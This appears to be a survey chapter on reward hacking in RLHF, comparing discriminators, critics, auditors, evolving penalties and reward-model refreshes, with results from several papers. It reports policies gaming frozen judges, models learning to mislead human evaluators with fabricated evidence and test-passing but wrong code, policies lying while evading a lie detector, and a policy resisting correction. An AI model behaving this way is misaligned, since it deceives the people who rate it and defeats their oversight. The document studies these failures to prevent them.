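In *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025) used this reward to train a policy that plays chords under a live melody. The policy must choose each chord before it receives the melody note that will sound with that chord. Imitating finished songs gives it no practice in recovering from mistakes, so they trained it further with reinforcement learning. The main reward came from frozen networks that estimate how well the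 chords fit the melody. Hand-written rules penalised faults such as long silences or playing one chord more than four times in a row.

Without a discriminator, the policy exploited the frozen networks by repeating a few simple chords that scored well. One musician said of such a system that "it just keeps giving me the same two chords". The rule against repetition did not prevent this, because a policy can obey it by alternating between two chords.

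Generative adversarial post-training (GAPT) adds a discriminator that learns to tell the policy's chord sequences from those in real songs. The discriminator's reward has the same weight as the other rewards. Repetitive chords get less reward from the discriminator because they are unlike real songs, and realistic chords that ignore the melody get low scores from the frozen networks.

A discriminator that learns too fast would leave the policy with little to learn from, so the schedule updates it less often than the policy. For the first 200 steps, the discriminator gets one update for every five policy updates. After that, it trains only when the average adversarial reward over the last three policy updates exceeds 1.0. Over 1,000 policy updates, the discriminator received 67 updates, 27 of them after the first 200 steps.

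If the discriminator were optimal for the current policy, the average adversarial reward could not exceed $\log 2$, or about 0.69, which the policy would reach by matching the data exactly. An average above the threshold of 1.0 therefore means that the discriminator is scoring the policy's current output too highly and needs retraining.

The table shows results on melodies from held-out songs and from a dataset not used in training. Harmony is the share of time the melody note belongs to the chord. Diversity is the Vendi Score, roughly the number of effectively different chord sequences.

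| System | Harmony, test songs | Diversity, test songs | Harmony, new dataset | Diversity, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
| ReaLchords, an earlier system | 0.484 | 21.0 | 0.475 | 8.4 |
| GAPT without the discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| GAPT | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Real songs | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

On the test songs, adding the discriminator closed about four-fifths of the gap in diversity between the policy and real songs. The result held across three training runs, where diversity averaged 25.5 with the discriminator and 20.9 without it. The gain in harmony was only slightly larger than the variation between runs. With a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, the discriminator raised diversity from 16.9 to 26.6. The diversity measure uses part of one of the frozen reward networks, so it is not fully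 independent of the training reward.

The version without the discriminator lost variety even though it had a KL penalty, which pulled the policy toward a model that sees the whole melody in advance. Wu and colleagues concluded that the penalty was not enough. But its weight was only 0.001, so a stronger penalty might have helped.

The discriminator did not prevent every exploit either. Without the hand-written rules, the policy learned to produce invalid sequences that broke the required format for starting and holding a chord. No real song contains such sequences, so an up-to-date discriminator should have rejected them. Restoring only the penalty for invalid output fixed the problem.

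Twelve experienced musicians then played with three of the systems without knowing which was which. They performed a fixed melody, improvised with a change of key, and improvised together with the system. On average, they rated GAPT highest for how well its harmony matched, how quickly it adapted, and how much control they felt they had. Its lead over ReaLchords was statistically significant for speed and control but not for harmony. The musicians didn't play with a version of GAPT without its discriminator, and ReaLchords also had less training data and no bonus for varied output, so the ratings don't show how much the discriminator contributed.

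### Frozen and updated judges compared

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Chi, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared a learning discriminator with a frozen one, rather than with none as in the music experiments. In distillation, a smaller "student" model learns from a stronger "teacher". The teacher here was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the researchers could collect its text but not see its probabilities. The discriminator learned to score the teacher's answer to a prompt above the student's, using the Bradley–Terry loss, while the student trained to raise its own score.

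In the frozen version, the student first learned to imitate the teacher's answers. The discriminator then trained on that student's output for two passes through the data and was then frozen. After about 300 steps of reinforcement learning, the student was exploiting the frozen discriminator with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the discriminator kept learning, training remained stable for all of its roughly 2,400 steps.

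This is a clear difference, but the updated discriminator didn't remove every discrepancy between the student and the teacher. On the main test set, the 7-billion-parameter student averaged 414 tokens per answer, compared with 329 for the teacher and 345 for the student before training. Chi and colleagues also considered answer length when choosing which saved version of each model to report. GPT-4o's ratings of that student rose from 48.7 to 50.8, compared with 49.2 for simple imitation of the teacher's answers and 51.7 for the teacher itself.

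The balance between the student and the discriminator mattered, as it does in GANs. Doubling the discriminator's size to 14 billion parameters lowered the student's score slightly, to 50.5. When the discriminator had no initial training, the student scored 49.0, no better than imitation.

Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, added replay to this method by filling half of each discriminator batch with comparisons from earlier versions of the student. The student still trained only on its new answers. The discriminator's accuracy on new answers fell below chance six times during training with the original method, and once with replay. Average performance against the original method improved by 1.0 to 2.0 percentage points. Updating a judge only on the latest output therefore works, but the judge can forget some of what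 it learned from earlier output.

A judge can also adapt by learning to find mistakes. In *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model called the critic reads a generator's answer and names one thing that is probably wrong with it, such as a false claim in a biography or a test that a program will fail. An external validator checks whether the critic is right. The critic earns a reward if the error is real, and the generator earns one if it isn't. *RLAC* compared a critic that learned throughout training with a frozen one on eight-sentence biographies.

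| Critic | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Updated | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The generator trained against the frozen critic had a slightly higher share of correct facts, partly because it stated fewer facts. The one trained against the updated critic stated more correct facts than before. The frozen critic also became less useful during training. The validator soon rejected about 81 per cent of its accusations, compared with about 60 per cent for the updated critic late in training.

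On programming problems, 42.3 per cent of the frozen critic's tests exposed real errors at first, but only 33.9 per cent did after three rounds. The updated critic's rate stayed above 39 per cent. The generator trained with the frozen critic solved 92.1 per cent of HumanEval, a standard benchmark, and the one trained with the updated critic solved 93.3 per cent. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the difference is two problems, and the frozen critic's decline is stronger evidence for updating the critic than these scores are.

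The validator is essential to this method. When the researchers replaced its verdicts on biographies with random ones, the share of correct facts fell to 60.7 per cent, below its level at the start of training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, a method designed to update a reward model without any outside source of labels. At each step, R2M trains the reward model to prefer the answer it scored highest over the one it scored lowest. The reward model also receives the policy's internal activations, the numbers that the policy computes while processing an answer. The table gives win rates for dialogue, with an 8-billion-parameter policy, and for summaries, with a smaller one.

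| Reward model | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Ordinary, scoring layer updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| With activations, frozen | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| With activations, updated (R2M) | 34.5% | 81.6% |

The large gap between the last two rows exaggerates the value of updating, because the parts of the frozen version that take the activations as input had never been trained. Replacing the activations with random noise gave similarly poor results for dialogue. The first two rows compare working reward models more directly, and in that comparison updating helped with dialogue but hurt summaries. R2M's better results suggest that the activations contain useful information. But if the reward model gives an exploit the highest score in a group, the next update will label that exploit as the preferred answer.

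### Penalties written during training

Another option is to leave the reward model unchanged and correct its errors separately. The evolving penalties that Baldo and colleagues used in their counselling experiment come from a method called Dynalize. Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 of the policy's recent answers, along with their scores and a note of which ones training is reinforcing. It looks for undesirable patterns that the reward model seems to favour and may add one new penalty, described in words. A smaller model then checks every answer against the current list, and the reward becomes

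$$r_t(x, y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x, y) - \lambda \sum_{j} h_j(x, y)$$

where $r_{\text{RM}}$ is the reward model's score, $h_j$ is 1 if the answer shows pattern $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. A penalty leaves the list once no answer in the sample triggers it.

Dynalize reads many answers at once, so it can detect faults that are invisible in a single answer. Beginning a counselling reply with "Okay" is harmless once, but it is a problem when most replies begin that way. GANs that show the discriminator several samples together, such as PacGAN, use the same principle. In a second task, creative writing, a policy trained on the reward model alone used the word "galactic" in almost every story, whatever the prompt.

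The table compares the two methods on separate benchmarks of counselling and creative writing. The late scores are averages over the last quarter of training.

| Training | Counselling, peak | Counselling, late | Writing, peak | Writing, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Dynalize | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Dynalize ended with lower reward model scores but better results on both benchmarks, and most of the gain lasted. The language model GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and judged the counselling benchmark, which could have favoured Dynalize. But when Kimi-K3 judged the conversations instead, the late scores were still higher with penalties (4.05) than without them (3.59).

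Dynalize adds a penalty only after an exploit has spread. Replies beginning with "Okay" became more common at the same rate under both methods until Dynalize added an explicit penalty for them. The most common patterns also persisted at low rates, so their penalties stayed on the list.

Retraining the reward model on the exploits that Dynalize found only led the policy to new exploits, but adding Dynalize to the retrained model again gave better results than using that model alone. Baldo and colleagues argue from this that continuing to look for exploits is more effective than a single correction, and that it requires less training because the policy doesn't have to start over. However, the model that checks for penalties is frozen, so a policy could in principle learn to disguise a pattern so that this model misses it.

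### An auditor trained first and then frozen

In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026), the adversarial training takes place before the main policy is trained. The method has two stages:

1. A policy called the Hacker trains to score highly with a frozen reward model while avoiding detection. A small network called the Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and learns to separate the Hacker's exploits from good answers.
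2. The Auditor is then frozen, and a new policy trains on the reward model's score multiplied by $A^\gamma$. Here $A$ is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that an answer is genuine, and $\gamma$ is 2 or 3.

In a test on high-scoring answers, the Auditor assigned an average probability of 0.89 to genuine answers and 0.21 to exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, an answer with a probability of 0.89 keeps 79 per cent of its reward, and one with a probability of 0.21 keeps 4 per cent.

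The first stage uses several methods from GAN training. For the first 200 steps, the Auditor gets one update for every five Hacker updates. After that, it trains only when the Hacker is evading detection. It also trains on a store of 1,000 exploits that it previously failed to detect, so that it doesn't forget them.

Beigi and colleagues tested the method on three known exploits. The table shows how often an 8-billion-parameter policy gave in to a user's mistaken objection, how long its summaries were, and how often it cheated on programming tests.

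| Training | Giving in | Summary length | Cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 142 tokens | 3.8% |
| Reward model only | 67.6% | 341 tokens | 56.9% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's answers | 43.1% | 184 tokens | 32.3% |
| Reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 157 tokens | 18.4% |

The Auditor reduced exploitation more than retraining the reward model on the same adversarial data did, and the policy stayed about as helpful as with the reward model alone. Beigi and colleagues attribute the difference to the Auditor working throughout training, whereas retraining is a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around. But the Auditor is frozen while the policy trains, so it is a one-time fix too. Its advantage may come from reading the reward model's activations or from multiplying the reward, rather than from adapting.

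They argue that the Auditor can safely stay frozen because it has already faced a policy trained specifically to evade it. The results support this for an ordinary policy trained on similar exploits, but are less reassuring about unfamiliar exploits. An Auditor trained to detect either giving in to users or long answers detected the other fairly well, but detection was much weaker when either training or testing involved cheating on code. A stronger test would train a new Hacker against the finished Auditor, as held-out classifiers test finished GANs.

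### Resemblance and merit

A discriminator and a reward model can both supply a reward, but they measure different things. Ma and colleagues proved that the optimal discriminator score for an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ in distillation is

$$r^*(x, y) = \log \frac{\tau(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where $\tau$ is the teacher's probability of giving that answer, $\pi$ is the student's, and $c(x)$ is the same for every answer to the prompt. Like the optimal discriminator's score in a GAN, it measures resemblance and has no term for quality.

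This is why a discriminator can block strange exploits without anyone having to anticipate them, identify them or explain what is wrong with them. Suppose the student gives a nonsensical answer once in 1,000 attempts and the teacher gives it once in a million. That answer scores 6.9 points lower than one both models give equally often. But an answer better than anything the teacher normally writes would receive the same low score if the two models gave it at those same rates. A chess program trained to resemble grandmasters would likewise lose reward for playing a stronger move that no grandmaster plays.

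The average of this score over the student's answers is the negative of the KL divergence from the teacher, apart from the constant. An ideal discriminator's reward therefore works like a KL penalty that pulls the policy towards the data instead of towards its starting model. Like the earlier penalty, it does not distinguish discoveries from exploits.

The weakness matters little while the policy is worse than the data. GAPT scored 0.497 for harmony on the test songs and real songs scored 0.727, so becoming more like real songs would generally improve the accompaniment. Even so, too much emphasis on resemblance was harmful, as doubling the weight of the adversarial reward reduced harmony to 0.456 without increasing diversity.

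The conflict grows as the policy catches up with its teacher. In the distillation experiments, GPT-4o gave the largest student a score of 52.1 and its teacher 51.7, though the student's answers were also about a third longer. If the student's higher score reflects better answers, an ideal discriminator would push it back towards the teacher.

The Auditor has a similar bias. Its examples of good answers are the answers preferred in the original human comparisons. Its examples of exploits are Hacker answers that outscore the preferred answer and differ from the rejected one in an unusual way, as measured by the reward model's activations. A truly better answer of a new kind could fit that description. The genuine answers in the test of the Auditor's confidence came from the comparison data, so the test doesn't show how often this happens.

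A judge that scores merit can reward answers better than any existing example. The critic in *RLAC*, for instance, can find no valid fault in a biography whose claims are all correct, even if it is better than every existing biography. But the method needs a validator that can check the facts, and many tasks don't have one. A reward model can also score an answer above everything in its training data, though its scores are least reliable for such answers.

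Engineers can combine a discriminator with other rewards by requiring resemblance to the data only where the data are a good guide. GAPT's discriminator receives the chords but not the melody, so it encourages realistic chord progressions, while the other rewards cover how well the chords fit the melody. When Wu and colleagues gave it the melody too, diversity on the test songs fell from 26.6 to 23.5 and harmony from 0.497 to 0.467. They suspected that the discriminator had begun to memorise particular pairs of melody and chords.

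## When the labels themselves can be exploited

A GAN's training program labels each sample from its own records, and the critic in *RLAC* had a validator to check it. When engineers refresh a reward model, they usually have only people's opinions of the answers. The argument for refreshing rests on four premises:

1. Each reward model is accurate on answers close to those in its training data.
2. The policy moves only a little between refreshes, so its answers stay close to that data.
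3. If the policy finds an exploit anyway, the exploit appears among the answers that people label next, and the new labels lower its score.
4. The labels are right.

If all four hold, each stretch of training either improves the policy or produces a mistake that the next refresh corrects. The policy gets better over time, even though a thorough search could exploit any one of the reward models. Co-adaptation likewise protects a GAN's generator without producing a robust judge.

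### Accuracy near the data

The first premise is only roughly true. Bai and colleagues updated their reward model on answers from RLHF policies, and it still misranked about a third of held-out pairs of such answers. Some of those errors may be harmless, but a policy can exploit the reward model if even one error consistently favours a kind of answer the policy can produce.

Engineers can compensate by making the second premise stricter. They can refresh the reward model more often, lower the learning rate or strengthen the KL penalty, so that the policy has less opportunity to exploit each reward model. If the reward model is less accurate, the policy has to change less between refreshes, and the same progress takes more rounds of labels. Whether refreshing works therefore depends partly on how many labels it needs.

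### A dispute about how many labels are enough

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, a March 2023 post by the research organisation FAR AI, argues that many plans for safe AI use one AI system to train or check another, and that the system in training will exploit its overseer if it can. Its comments include a long exchange about whether this is a serious problem for RLHF.

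One commenter argued that exploitation of the reward model is mainly a problem of sample efficiency, meaning how much a system improves for each label. The reward model only has to capture people's preferences about the answers the current policy gives, and each batch of labels allows a little more optimisation. If the policy finds an exploit, people rate those answers lower and training continues. The commenter thought that RLHF already needed few enough labels to be practical, that larger models needed fewer, and that companies had strong commercial reasons to keep improving it.

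A defender of the post largely accepted this for ordinary RLHF with regular refreshes. At worst, the policy would move from one exploit to the next and never become useful, which would be wasteful but probably not dangerous. But the defender doubted that the number of labels needed would stay manageable. It might grow in proportion to the difficulty of the task if the reward model generalizes from each correction, or exponentially if the model needs a separate correction for most exploits.

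To see how large that difference could be, suppose an exploit is some combination of 20 features that an answer either has or lacks. A reward model that learns from each correction which feature was at fault might need about 20 corrections, while one that learns only about the exact combination it was shown could need up to $2^{20}$, about a million. The defender pointed out that image classifiers remain easy to fool even after training on many adversarial examples, and saw no reason why corrections in RLHF would generalise better.

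The two also disagreed about superhuman tasks. The defender thought RLHF had needed few labels because it mostly brought out abilities the language model already had from imitating human text. Teaching a model to do something better than any person, the defender argued, would take far more reinforcement learning, and people could not label answers fast enough. The commenter replied that a model may have to be more capable than the people it imitates to predict them well, so bringing out existing abilities might be enough even for superhuman performance.

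Later evidence supports parts of both positions. Refreshing helped in experiments by Bai and colleagues and by Wolf and colleagues, and in Wolf's experiments a few rounds brought most of the benefit. But when Baldo and colleagues retrained a reward model on 20 known exploits, the next policy found mostly different ones, as one would expect if corrections generalise poorly. Developers have also turned to automatic checks for their longest training runs instead of collecting human labels at the same pace, but this avoids the shortage of labels only where such checks exist.

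The exchange was mostly about the second and third premises. The commenter granted at the start that RLHF requires people the policy can't fool, but treated this as a separate problem. The defender agreed that corrections stop working when a task is too complex for people to judge.

### Rolling the policy back

The defender also worried about a problem that more labels would not solve. If a reward model rewards some bad behaviour for a while before a refresh corrects the model, further training may remove the behaviour, or it may teach the policy to continue it in ways the new reward model doesn't detect. The commenter thought that occasional training on exploits would have little effect on how a policy behaves in general.

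One way to avoid the risk is to discard any policy that has trained on a faulty reward. The defender suggested the following procedure:

1. Save a copy of the policy, then train the policy against the current reward model.
2. Have people label the trained policy's answers, and retrain the reward model on those labels.
3. Go back to the saved copy and train it again, this time against the new reward model.
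4. Repeat until people approve of the result, then save that policy as the new starting point.

Engineers use the policies that learn exploits only to reveal those exploits. Ideally, the policy they keep has never been rewarded for one. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes a similar proposal and notes that the overseer then only has to avoid being exploited by the same attack twice. Engineers could also compare a policy trained against the older overseer with one trained from the same saved copy against the newer overseer. A large difference would suggest that one of the policies had found an exploit.

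The drawback is repeated work. If each stretch of training takes three attempts on average, the method requires about three times as much training and labelling as ordinary refreshes. The defender expected the method to be much less efficient and suggested using the slowdown to measure how much a lack of robustness reduces efficiency.

Wolf and colleagues tested something close to this by returning to the supervised model in every round. This was their safest option, because policies that continued from an exploited state often failed to recover. Returning to the last approved policy would keep more of the earlier progress, but it relies on people to decide when a policy is good enough to save. If an exploit fools them, they will approve a policy that has it, and every later attempt will start from that policy.

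### When one exploit is tolerable

Even perfect refreshing corrects an exploit only after the policy has found it. Whether that is soon enough depends on what the exploit does in the meantime.

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives the example of a self-driving car whose reward model assigns 1 point for reaching the destination and −10 for crashing. The model also mistakenly assigns 3 points for circling the block whenever the car passes road signs with certain stickers. Someone who placed the stickers could make the car drive in circles, but the passengers would lose only time. They would also notice, so the next labels could correct the score.

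If the error were in the score for crashing, the same refresh would come only after the car had crashed. More frequent refreshes would reduce the number of crashes but couldn't prevent the first one. The engineers would have to find that error while the car was still in a simulator, where a crash does no damage and people can label it. An exploit during training is therefore usually tolerable if the policy can't yet affect anything outside the training environment. Once a policy can send messages, spend money or change files, some of its mistakes can't be undone.

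The post singles out corrigibility, a system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, as a high-stakes case. A policy that learned to resist correction could prevent the refresh meant to fix it. A refresh also can't fix an exploit that people never notice, even if each instance does little harm, because nobody will label it as a mistake.

### People as a frozen judge

A GAN's labels are correct by construction, so even a flawless generated photograph is still labeled as generated. In RLHF, the label depends on how a person judges the answer, so the policy's output can influence the label.

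A reward model's error therefore has two parts. Write $r(y)$ for its score for an answer $y$, $h(y)$ for the score that would predict the raters' choices perfectly, and $q(y)$ for the answer's true quality:

$$r(y) - q(y) = \big[r(y) - h(y)\big] + \big[h(y) - q(y)\big]$$

A refresh shrinks the first bracket by bringing the reward model closer to the raters. The second bracket is the raters' own error, which the refresh trains the reward model to reproduce. Unless someone changes how the raters work, they act as a frozen judge, and the policy can exploit them like any other frozen judge.

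Random mistakes by raters do little harm. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10 per cent chance that a rater would answer at random, which changes the predicted probability of preferring answer A to

$$0.9 \times P(A \text{ preferred to } B) + 0.05$$

where $P$ is the Bradley–Terry probability. This pulls every preference towards 50 per cent but never past it, so the better answer still wins most comparisons and extra labels average out the noise.

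Collecting more labels does not correct mistakes that raters make consistently. Suppose raters prefer a convincing wrong answer to a plain correct one 60 per cent of the time. More labels only make the estimate of that preference more precise. A reward model that predicts it perfectly scores the wrong answer about 0.4 points higher. If the reference model gives both answers equally often and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.1, the optimal policy gives the wrong answer about 58 times as often as the correct one.

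OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early case from the project that produced the 2017 method. A robot that was supposed to grasp objects instead learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's position. Evaluators watching the video could not judge depth well enough to tell the difference.

The method collects labels throughout training, but fresh labels could not correct this error because the evaluators would approve the trick again. A held-out reward model trained on the same evaluators' choices would have scored it highly too. The team fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

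### Evaluators misled by trained models

A robot hand in front of a camera is easy to explain once someone notices it, but errors in a long argument or a computer program can be much harder to find. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing.

They used two tasks with known correct answers. In the first, a 7-billion-parameter model read a story, chose between two answers to a question, and argued for its choice. In the second, another model of the same size wrote programs to solve difficult problems. For the story questions, they trained one policy against a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another against a general reward model fitted to preferences from Chatbot Arena, a public website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the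 model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study found that people mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

Wen and colleagues then hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python to judge 250 questions per task. The readers could see the story and had three minutes per question. The students had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. None of the judges knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The last column of the table covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong.

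| Task and reward | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, task-specific reward model | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

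Approval rose in every case, but the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. They had not become careless, since the readers used their full three minutes for both versions and the programmers spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model.

The trained models learned to invent more believable evidence, to argue consistently for one answer, and to write tangled programs that still passed simple tests. Some incorrect programs passed every test an evaluator wrote, even though the model had never seen those tests. When Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness instead, accuracy improved and the models misled people far less often.

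This experiment did not include a refresh, but the evaluators' verdicts resemble the labels that a refresh would collect. Evaluators caught 59 per cent of the policy's wrong answers before it was trained against the task-specific reward model, and only 35 per cent afterwards. The labels for a refresh would therefore have included fewer corrections at the stage when more were needed.

### Faults in the experiment

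The size of these effects is now in doubt. In 2026, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the original code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the model had often been unable to answer correctly. The stories average about 5,000 tokens, but the program cut them off after a few hundred. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened stories no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received no story, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it against the text.

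Chandna and colleagues reran the version with the general reward model, using a newer language model that could fit the whole story in its context. They gave the full text to both the policy and the reward model and let the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

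They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. In the programming task, the text of about a third of the problems was cut short, and a tight limit on output length may have encouraged dense, unreadable code. They accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, and that this has happened in commercial systems trained on users' ratings. But they object to treating this experiment as a measure of ordinary RLHF.

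The forum version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, includes a reply from the original team. They argue that many developers outside the largest labs also have to shorten their inputs, and say they deliberately withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who lack the time to check a long source.

The study is thus weak evidence about how often RLHF misleads people, but the two sets of results are consistent. The policy learned to persuade when the judge could not check its answers, and to answer correctly when the judge could, because correct answers then received more reward. The fourth premise is most likely to fail on tasks where the raters cannot check the answer in the time they have.

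### Helping the people who label

If raters miss errors, engineers can give them tools to find more. But a tool can have errors too, and if the labels depend on it, training can reward the policy for exploiting those errors.

Cundy and Gleave (2025) studied this in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using a lie detector that reads a language model's internal activations. They built 65,000 examples, each with a truthful answer and a deceptive one that contradicted information in the prompt. They trained the detector on 5 per cent of the examples and used it to help a simulated labeller label the rest. The labeller scored a truthful answer 1, a detected lie −1 and an undetected lie 2. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, it preferred an undetected lie to the truth 73 per cent of the time.

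If the detector catches a share $t$ of all lies, a policy that lies indiscriminately earns on average

$$2(1 - t) - t = 2 - 3t$$

Once the detector catches more than a third of lies, lying earns less on average than the 1 point for telling the truth. Beyond that point, lying earns more only if the policy concentrates on lies that the detector tends to miss. A better detector misses fewer lies, but any it does miss still earn more than the truth.

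Whether the policies found such lies depended on how they were trained. Under reinforcement learning, in which a policy tries out new answers, some policies lied in more than 85 per cent of their answers while evading the detector. If the detector was accurate enough or the KL penalty strong enough, reinforcement learning produced honest policies instead. Training directly on the labelled pairs, without generating new answers, kept deception below 25 per cent at realistic levels of detector accuracy.

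So correction can either remove an exploit or hide it, depending partly on how far the policy explores. Policies that stayed close to an honest starting point were less likely to learn evasion, which supports the second premise. Cundy and Gleave collected labels only once, so they did not test whether refreshes would have helped. New labels made with the same detector would have missed the same lies, so the engineers would also have had to retrain the detector on those lies, which requires someone who can recognise them.

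A critic can also help the judge by pointing out possible errors. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google Gemini model to solve mathematics problems and to criticise its own solutions. A weaker, frozen Gemini model read each solution and its critique, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. The solver's reward was the share of votes that judged the answer correct, and the critic's was the remaining share. The researchers used the known answers only to measure the results.

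Without a critic, the solver soon learned to exploit the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell and the judge's verdicts became less reliable. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and kept accuracy near its peak. The critic raised peak accuracy only slightly, from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent, which closed about 45 per cent of the gap to the 77.3 per cent reached by training on the known answers. Staying near the peak matters more in practice, because engineers without known answers can't tell when to stop training.

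Here the judge never changed, but the critic kept learning to find faults in the solver's latest work. Kenton and colleagues expect this to work better than updating a reward model as AI systems become more capable, because the critic improves along with the solver, but they did not compare the two directly. Their judge was a language model, and they cite mixed results from earlier studies of debate with human judges. The first studies found that debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy, while a later one found that it helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4.

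A critic can exploit the judge too. In early runs with no length limit, the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Kenton and colleagues think this probably happens by default. They prevented it by penalising critiques that exceeded a set limit of at most 150 words, which also left the critic less room to explain a real error.
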